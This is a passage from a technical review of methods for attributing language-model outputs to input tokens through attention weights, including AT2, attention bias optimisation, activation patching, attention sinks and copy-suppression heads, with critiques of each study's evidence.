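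Testing every combination of n words takes 2ⁿ tests, or over a million for 20 words. In *XPROMPT*, Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024) instead search for one important combination. In their example prompt, "Write a story about the doctor and his patient", removing "doctor" or "patient" alone changes little because the model can infer the missing word from the other. They argue that a method that removes one word at a time would therefore rank "his" as most important.

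Their method looks for the k tokens whose joint removal most reduces the probability of the original output:

1. Calculate how strongly the output responds to a small change in each token, and start by masking the k tokens with the largest responses.
2. Swap one masked token for an unmasked one, favouring tokens with large responses.
3. Keep the swap if it makes the original output less likely, and repeat.

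They tested it with Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B on general instructions, news summaries and a third text-generation dataset. The method handles redundancy better than removing one word at a time, but it is less suited to testing the argument because it returns a set of words of a chosen size without dividing the credit among them, and it uses gradients to guide the search. If redundant words have small gradients, as Edin and colleagues' result about attention scores suggests, the search may take a long time to reach them.

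*AttnTrace* handles redundancy by running the model on random subsets of the context and averaging the attention weights. Passages that could each produce the output then appear together less often, so attention is less divided among them. On one question-answering dataset, it identified planted passages with precision and recall of 0.95, compared with 0.80 for a leading method based on repeated removals. It took about 10 seconds per output, while the removal-based method took over 100.

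### Learning which heads to trust

In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, Attribution with Attention (AT2), researchers run many removals once and use the results to interpret attention weights in new texts. AT2 gives each part of the context, called a source, the score

score(s) = Σ θₕ × Attnₕ(s)

The sum runs over all heads in all layers. Attnₕ(s) is head h's attention to the source while the model generates the output, averaged over the output's tokens, and θₕ is a learned coefficient. If a head has a large coefficient, its attention to a source predicts well what happens when that source is removed.

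To learn the coefficients, the researchers took 2,000 examples and ran 32 random removals on each. Every source had a 50% chance of being removed, and no head could attend to a removed source. They adjusted the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the summed scores of the remaining sources and the output's log-odds. Training takes about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes.

One test measured how far the output's log-probability fell after removing the five highest-scoring sources. Another measured how well the scores predicted the ranking of many random removals. On Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, AT2 performed about as well as fitting a new model to many removals for each output. It consistently beat gradients and plain averages of attention over heads, which did badly on Phi-3.5-mini.

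Once trained, AT2 takes less than half the time of one forward pass, whereas repeated removal needs at least 32 passes for similar accuracy. The time saved makes up for the training time after about 2,000 outputs. In one example, when Phi-3.5-mini stated the length of a football player's shortest field goal, AT2 gave high scores to words related to the answer, while average attention ranked an apparently arbitrary word first.

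These results suggest that attention weights contain a lot of information about influence if researchers know which heads to use. But AT2 only partly solves the problem of associated words. It has one coefficient per head instead of a gain for each word and candidate, so within a single head it still ranks words by attention. It also counts only attention from the output's tokens, so a word that acts only through relay and gets no attention from those tokens would score zero.

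Cohen-Wang and colleagues say that attention weights miss interactions between tokens, and the redundant pair above is one example. They also point out that fast implementations of attention don't store the weights, so AT2 may have to recompute them. Researchers disagree about how well the coefficients transfer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues got similar results whether they trained on general examples or on the task itself, but *AttnTrace* suggests that the important heads may depend on the task.

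### Changing attention by a small amount

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, adjust attention without removing anything. Their method, attention bias optimisation, adds a learned number αᵢ to every attention score for token i before the softmax, in all heads and layers. It chooses the numbers to minimise

−log P(target token) + λ Σᵢ σ(αᵢ)

The first term rewards biases that make the target more likely. The second penalises large biases on many tokens, using σ to map each bias to a value between 0 and 1. The resulting αᵢ are the importance scores.

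An initial experiment showed that such biases can change an answer. The researchers put three contradictory passwords in one long text, and the model favoured the first, "Yin". As they increased the bias towards the second, "Vin", its probability rose from about 14% to about 40%, and "Vin" became the model's answer.

Their main test hid a single password in irrelevant text and asked the model for it. They then calculated what share of each method's total score fell on the relevant part, meaning the instructions, the sentence with the password and the question. With 10,000 tokens of text, existing methods put over 90% of their scores on the irrelevant part. The table gives the share on the relevant part for Mistral-7B.

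| Method | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal score for every token | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 5.6% |
| Attention bias optimisation | 45.3% | 15.4% |

The new method does better, but it still puts about 85% of its total score on irrelevant text at 10,000 tokens. The "over 90%" figure overstates the problem, because only about 72 of the 10,000 tokens are relevant and tiny scores on the rest add up. On average, AT2 still scored a relevant token about eight times as high as an irrelevant one, and the new method about 25 times as high.

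The test assumes that irrelevant text has no influence, but "Computers are useful" was also irrelevant, and it changed the logits. Some of the supposedly misplaced score may reflect real effects of the distracting text.

Repeated words also cause a problem, because the biases show where extra attention would help, not what attention did in the original run. In the "doctor" example, the earlier "doctor" has the highest gain, so moving attention there raises the logit most. Attention bias optimisation would probably rank it first, although that word supplied only 16% of the logit. Zhang and colleagues add that the optimisation can vary between runs and requires a lot of compute at scale.

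### Do patching results agree with attention weights?

Liu, Mao and Wen (2025), in *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, compared the two in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model had to say whether a document answered a query, or which of two documents was more relevant. They ran the model once with the correct answer "yes" and once with the correct answer "no". They then repeated the second run with one component's value from the first, and measured how much of the original answer returned:

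indirect effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

LD is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". A result of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the answer.

Across heads, the effect of patching a head's output at the query's positions correlated with the effect of patching only its attention scores from the query to the document. The correlation was 0.65 when the model judged one document and 0.82 when it compared two. Some correlation is inevitable because a head's output depends on its attention scores, but these results still suggest that where these heads attend accounts for much of their effect.

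The researchers also scored each head from its attention weights alone, based on how much more strongly the query attended to a relevant document than to an irrelevant one. They described the relationship between this score and the patching effects as "not so obvious", although two of the most influential heads did score highly. Changing a head's attention pattern could therefore reveal its importance much better than inspecting the pattern did.

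Even the strongest heads at the query's positions had an indirect effect of only about 0.1. Liu and colleagues then replaced the outputs of groups of heads with their average values:

| Heads replaced | Accuracy score (F1), judging one document |
|---|---|
| none | 0.91 |
| 80 random heads | 0.91 |
| top 20 at the document's positions | 0.90 |
| top 20 at the query's positions | 0.81 |
| top 20 at the last token | 0.55 |
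| all four top-20 groups (the fourth at the instruction) | 0.47 |

Guessing would give an F1 score of 0.5. The heads at the document's positions barely mattered on their own, possibly because other components held the same information.

### Unnatural inputs, compensation and cost

Deleting "doctor" from the example leaves "After the left the hospital", which would rarely appear in training data. Part of the change in the model's output could therefore be due to the bad grammar. Replacing "doctor" with another noun keeps the grammar, but the new word's associations may also affect the output, so a careful study would average over several replacements.

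Edits inside the model can also create states that no ordinary text would produce. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot-control model on two tokens that receive extra attention, the first and last in a planned sequence of actions. Blocking those tokens or setting their value vectors to zero changed the robot's success rate by less than 4 percentage points. Giving them value vectors from a different scene lowered it by 3.2 to 7.2 points, and doing the same to two other tokens lowered it by 28.4 points. Replacing a value vector with a misleading one can do more harm than zeroing it, so results from the two methods are not interchangeable.

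Compensation by other heads distorts results even when the edit is realistic. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two children who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later, so removing Suzy's throw changes nothing. Removing the name movers in GPT-2 small similarly leads their backup heads to compensate. Scored separately, the name movers had an effect of 0.14 and the backups 0.74. When the researchers held later components at their original values so that they could not compensate, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

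An intervention measures what a head did in the original run if the other components are held fixed, and whether the head was necessary if they are allowed to change. The first measure is more relevant to the claim that attention to "patient" produced "doctor". Changes in the other components could also explain some very small effects. When *The Intrusion Pathway* stopped eight copying heads from attending to a useful and an irrelevant statement, the logit of the right answer fell by only 0.026 to 0.145 across five models. Either those heads mattered little or other heads compensated for them.

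Checking for compensation takes many runs. Patching each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B on 100 pairs of prompts requires 102,400 runs, and patching every pair of heads would require about 52 million. *Slaying the Hydra* keeps the number of runs from growing with the number of heads by learning which sets of heads are worth testing. The same approach could in principle choose which sets of words to test, since n words also have 2ⁿ possible sets.

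## When is attention rank a good guide, and when does it mislead the other way?

Patching every head in a model can take more than 100,000 runs, while an attention rank takes one. That makes the rank useful where it is roughly right, and some evidence suggests it often is when a model copies. In Ren and Wang's base models, attention to a repeated word predicted how much repetition helped, and on some models the attention-only version of LOCOS did as well as the full method. In other cases, the rank can overstate what attention contributed, the opposite of the error in the "doctor" example. A word can rank first and add nothing to the output, or even make itself less likely.

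### Copying tokens and copying words

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, tested how well attention identifies the heads that copy, using four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured each head in two ways:

1. They wrote a prompt that repeats a string of random tokens, so that the model can predict the next token by copying. In a second prompt, they replaced the first copy of the string, which left nothing to copy. They inserted the head's output from the first prompt into the second and recorded how much the probability of the right token rose.
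2. They recorded how much attention the head gave to the token it was about to copy. They multiplied each weight by the length of the value vector and rescaled the results to sum to 1, so this was not the raw attention weight.

In Llama-2-7B, the two measures correlated at 0.63 across heads. The researchers then looked for heads that copy whole words made of several tokens. Such a head should make a word's second token more likely even before the model has written the first, and should attend to the end of the word's earlier occurrence. For this kind of copying, the correlation was 0.44.

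In a linear fit, attention would therefore account for about 40% of the variation between heads in copying tokens and about 19% in copying words. The correlations were significant in all four models, although Feucht and colleagues call the scatterplots noisy. This supports using attention to find copying heads, but it is weaker support for using attention to rank the words that a single head reads, because the study compared different heads.

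The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. Llama-2-7B splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". When the model is about to write "window" again, the token-copying heads attend to the earlier "window", and the word-copying heads attend to "ane". A test that counts only attention on the earlier "window" would score the word-copying heads poorly even though they are copying "windowpane". Adding up the attention on all three tokens would avoid this.

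Replacing the token-copying heads' outputs with averages stopped Llama-2-7B from copying nonsense, but it could still translate words and name synonyms. Doing the same to the word-copying heads damaged translation but left nonsense copying intact. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either change, so each set of heads can reproduce them without the other. With 32 token-copying heads turned off, the model paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines".

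### Any word in the prompt gains

A word can become more likely because it appeared earlier, even without related words in the context. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, put a single random word, such as "Promotion", before an unrelated question about the colour of mangoes. The random word's logit rose in all five models they tested, an effect they call contextual entrainment. Words in distracting context typically started with a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001, and the context could multiply it by 10 to 100.

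This is good evidence that same-token contributions are common, because an isolated random word has no related words around it to explain the gain. Meaning still affected the size of the gain. In Llama-3.1-8B, a word's logit rose by 3.7 on average after a true statement containing it and by 4.7 after a false one.

Niu and colleagues then searched for the heads responsible. They gave each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads an on-off switch and used gradient descent to find a small set whose removal most widened the gap between the right answer and the distracting word. For questions about capital cities, they found 36 such heads. The table gives averages for the distracting word on facts not used in the search.

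| | Logit without context | Logit with context | Rise | Rank without context | Rank with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heads on | 8.75 | 12.99 | 4.24 | 1,757 | 38 |
| 36 heads off | 7.87 | 8.01 | 0.14 | 1,707 | 1,290 |

These are ranks among the model's candidates for the next token, not attention ranks. Switching off the 36 heads removed almost all of the rise in the logit and did little harm to other tasks. The selected heads differed across 15 types of question, with 30 to 110 heads for each type. The experiment changed the heads' outputs but didn't test their attention weights, so it doesn't show that the distracting word ranked highly in these heads' attention.

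One of the examples suggests that the 36 heads also support words associated with those in the prompt. The prompt stated that the capital of Germany is Moscow, then asked for the capital of Nigeria. "Berlin", which was not in the prompt, became the model's second choice, and "Moscow" became its fourth. With the heads off, "Berlin" fell to 53rd and "Moscow" to 68th. The heads could have written "Berlin" directly, or they could have passed on information about Germany that a feed-forward network turned into "Berlin".

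### One early word, many later steps

Attention can also help show when an earlier word matters. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied three reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Working that starts with "Okay" tends to be much longer than working that starts with "First".

The researchers took the first 200 tokens of some written reasoning, changed only the first token, and let the model continue. Replacing "Okay" or "Alright" with "First" cut the smallest model's remaining reasoning on a set of school maths problems from an average of 1,461 tokens to 525. The other 199 tokens were the same, so the opening word must have kept some influence of its own.

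They then measured how much the opening word changed the model's predictions at each later position. The most sensitive 10% of positions accounted for about 69% to 82% of the total change. Within a text, this sensitivity had an average rank correlation of 0.32 to 0.40 with attention to the opening word. Part of this correlation could arise because both quantities vary with distance, but removing linear trends over position lowered it only to between 0.25 and 0.38.

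Blocking attention to the opening word at the sensitive positions reduced the difference in length between text opening with "Okay" and text opening with "First" by 51% to 96%. Blocking it at every third position had less effect, although it covered more positions. The researchers chose the sensitive positions by their measured effect, so choosing positions by attention alone might have produced a less effective set.

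Here, attention was a moderate guide to an influence unrelated to repetition. The models were not writing "Okay" again, so a direct attention-rank test would have missed this use of the attention weights.

### Why distance limits association

The tests of distant text in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* provide the strongest evidence against a broad claim about association. Models could answer questions that described an item without using its exact word when the item was nearby, but not when it was far back in the text. The table shows this decline as the share of questions each model answered correctly.

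| Type of question and distance | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description, 1,000 tokens | 95% | 89% | 99% |
| Description, 5,000 tokens | 63% | 44% | 84% |
| Description, 20,000 tokens | not tested | 17% | 75% |
| Description, longest distance | 7% | 9% | 0% |
| Exact word, longest distance | 89% | 94% | 94% |

The longest distance was 32,000 tokens for Mistral and 128,000 for the Llama models. The background text sometimes differed, so small differences between rows mean little. Even so, the larger model could use descriptions over a much greater distance before losing that ability.

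A distant "patient" can support "doctor" directly only if a head attends to it. In the earlier example, "patient" had an attention weight of 0.35 and added 2.1 to the logit of "doctor". With a weight of 0.001, it would add only 0.006. If distant words receive attention mainly when they match a word in the current text, most related words far back will add very little by the association route, however much they would add at a higher weight.

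Within a sentence or a paragraph, this limit hardly applies. The same paper recorded where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attended in passages from four novels. Leaving out the first 64 tokens, line breaks and a few other positions that attract attention regardless of content, the rest of the attention divided as follows:

| Where the attention went | Share |
|---|---|
| The current token and the 64 before it | 52.5% |
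| Content words further back | 18.4% |
| Function words and punctuation further back | 17.3% |
| Earlier occurrences of the current token, and tokens next to them | 5.9% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, quotation marks and similar | 5.8% |

More than half of this attention went to nearby text, where "patient", "hospital" and "nurse" would be. The paper found that copying from nearby positions did little to predict the model's next word. But this finding covers only copying, so it doesn't show how much these heads promote "doctor" when they attend to "patient".

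Distant copying can also depend on related context. In Mistral, a group of 16 heads often attended to an earlier occurrence of the current word, and the word after that occurrence was a useful prediction of the model's next word. Sometimes these heads attended to a better occurrence than the one found by matching the longest phrase. In about 80% of those cases, the words just before the heads' chosen occurrence did not match the current text at all. The chosen occurrence was typically in the same scene or about the same person. This looks like steering, although the researcher did not switch off any heads to confirm it.

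Models can use association to reach further back if they work in two stages. When they first wrote down the name of the item a question described, Mistral's correct answers at 32,000 tokens rose from 9 out of 81 to 56, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 13 to 61 at 128,000 tokens. The description helped the model produce the name, and the name then matched the distant passage. A rank test on the final answer would detect the copying from the distant passage but miss the description that led to it.

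### High attention with little effect

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that many heads attend to regardless of its meaning. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found sinks across a range of models, including small ones, and even when the input was random tokens. In Llama-3-8B, the first token's key points in nearly the same direction as most queries, so it scores highly with almost any query. Its value vectors are much shorter than average, so a large weight on it adds little to the head's output.

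Gu and colleagues trace sinks at least partly to the softmax, which forces a head's attention weights to sum to 1, so the head must put weight somewhere even when no token is useful to it. When they trained models of up to 1 billion parameters with a function that lacks this constraint, no sinks appeared.

Sinks received 60% of all attention in the Mistral study, which counted several kinds of position as sinks. In the two layers tested, spreading a head's sink attention evenly over the latest 64 tokens did more harm than switching off the head. Attending to a sink therefore seems to be a way of turning a head off.

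This can make a direct test overstate a word's contribution. Suppose a text without a start marker begins with "honey", and the model later writes "honey" again. The earlier "honey" would rank first in many heads because it is at the start of the text.

Distant function words, such as articles, may be another case. They received 17.3% of Mistral's remaining attention, but a copying rule based on the heads that attended to them most improved predictions by at most 0.14 percentage points. Rules that used no attention did better. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* concludes that these words carry no information the model uses.

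The test does not fully support that conclusion, because it would not detect information that a comma or "the" had collected from other words. Common tokens seemed to collect information this way in Wang, Yue and colleagues' deletion experiment. A distant "the" may therefore contribute little as a word while its position still passes on useful information from other words.

### Attending to a word to suppress it

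Some heads attend to a word and make it less likely. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied two of them in the last two layers of GPT-2 small. In sentences where the model should write "Mary" and not "John", these heads attend more to "Mary" and lower its score.

The two suppressing heads attend to "Mary" because earlier heads, the name movers, have already made it likely. When researchers replaced the input these two heads receive from the name movers with the name movers' output on sentences about unrelated names, the difference between attention to "Mary" and attention to "John" shrank to 0.08 in one head and 0.0006 in the other. A high rank for "Mary" in these heads therefore indicates that the model already favoured the name, but their attention to it makes the name less likely. This also helps explain why removing the name movers did so little damage, since the two heads then suppress "Mary"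 less.

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, found the same two heads active when the prompt contained a false statement. They told the model that Google developed the iPhone, then asked it to complete a sentence about who developed the iPhone. Across 10,000 prompts of this kind, GPT-2 small favoured the false answer 96% of the time. The two heads attended mainly to the false answer, here "Google", and each lowered its logit by about 1.1. Together, the two heads supplied about 70% of the support that heads gave to the true answer over the false one.

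The researchers then multiplied these two attention weights by five after the softmax. The true answer won in about half of the prompts, up from 4%, so more attention to "Google" had made "Google" less likely. In Pythia-6.9B, a larger model, the same change to three heads raised the true answer's share from 30% to about 50%. They chose the multiplier because it produced the most true answers, so these figures are probably close to the largest effect.

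The later study extended the finding to a second family of models, but both families are old. The role of such heads can also vary between versions of the same model. *Copy Suppression* reports that in another training run of GPT-2 small, one head compensated for missing name movers in a similar way but attended equally to both names. Averaging attention over all heads would hide these differences, because it counts a head that copies a word the same as a head that suppresses it.

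### Does extra attention change the output?

In 2019, researchers disagreed about whether attention weights explain the decisions of text classifiers. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that the weights often correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could produce nearly the same prediction. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) similarly found that, in many cases, setting the largest weight to zero did not change the decision. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations. Their best reply was that a model learns its weights together with its other parts, so imposing different weights afterwards doesn't show that the learned ones are arbitrary. They also found that the learned weights helped simpler classifiers that processed each word separately. The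 most useful result for rank tests is Jain and Wallace's finding that, on film reviews, attention had an average correlation of 0.37 with gradient-based importance when the network had mixed information between words beforehand, and about 0.65 when it had not. This fits the relay route, in which attention to a position is a poor guide to the word there. But these classifiers chose labels rather than writing words, so neither side tested whether a repeated word's rank shows why a model repeated it.

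In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a fixed amount to the attention score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark in models that generate text. They did this before the softmax, in all heads and layers. Adding 2 multiplies a token's exponential by about 7.4, but boosting many tokens also raises the softmax denominator. The average attention to the boosted tokens rose by only 16% to 24%.

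Predictions did not improve significantly in GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B. In Llama-3.2-3B they got worse, by up to 5 percentage points on the study's measure, though this comes from only two runs. OPT-1.3B did slightly better at short distances and slightly worse at longer ones, with almost no effect overall. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens matter because of the information their positions hold, not because of how much attention they receive.

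The evidence for that conclusion is limited. Moving attention towards a word changes a logit only if the word's gain differs from the head's average, and a change applied to every head can help in some and harm in others. Individual heads could therefore still have strong effects even when there is no overall effect. Ortu and colleagues found strong effects with just two heads. Dangal and Shakya also confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens, but many of the distances where they found no benefit were much longer.

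Another experiment tested whether models whose attention falls faster with distance are worse at recalling facts. Each text contained four facts about people with invented names, and the model had to rank the right name above the other three. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

| | Llama-3.2-1B | OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in attention between 5 and 80 tokens | 90% | 82% |
| Success when the fact was 10 tokens back | 35.5% | 36.0% |
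| Success when the fact was 80 tokens back | 58.5% | 84.0% |

At 80 tokens, OPT kept more of its attention than the other model and also recalled more. This is the order we would predict from attention, though Dangal and Shakya describe it as the opposite. A stronger argument for their view is that both models did better at 80 tokens than at 10, even though average attention had fallen. But that comparison also has a problem, because moving the fact further back changed the spacing between the four facts.
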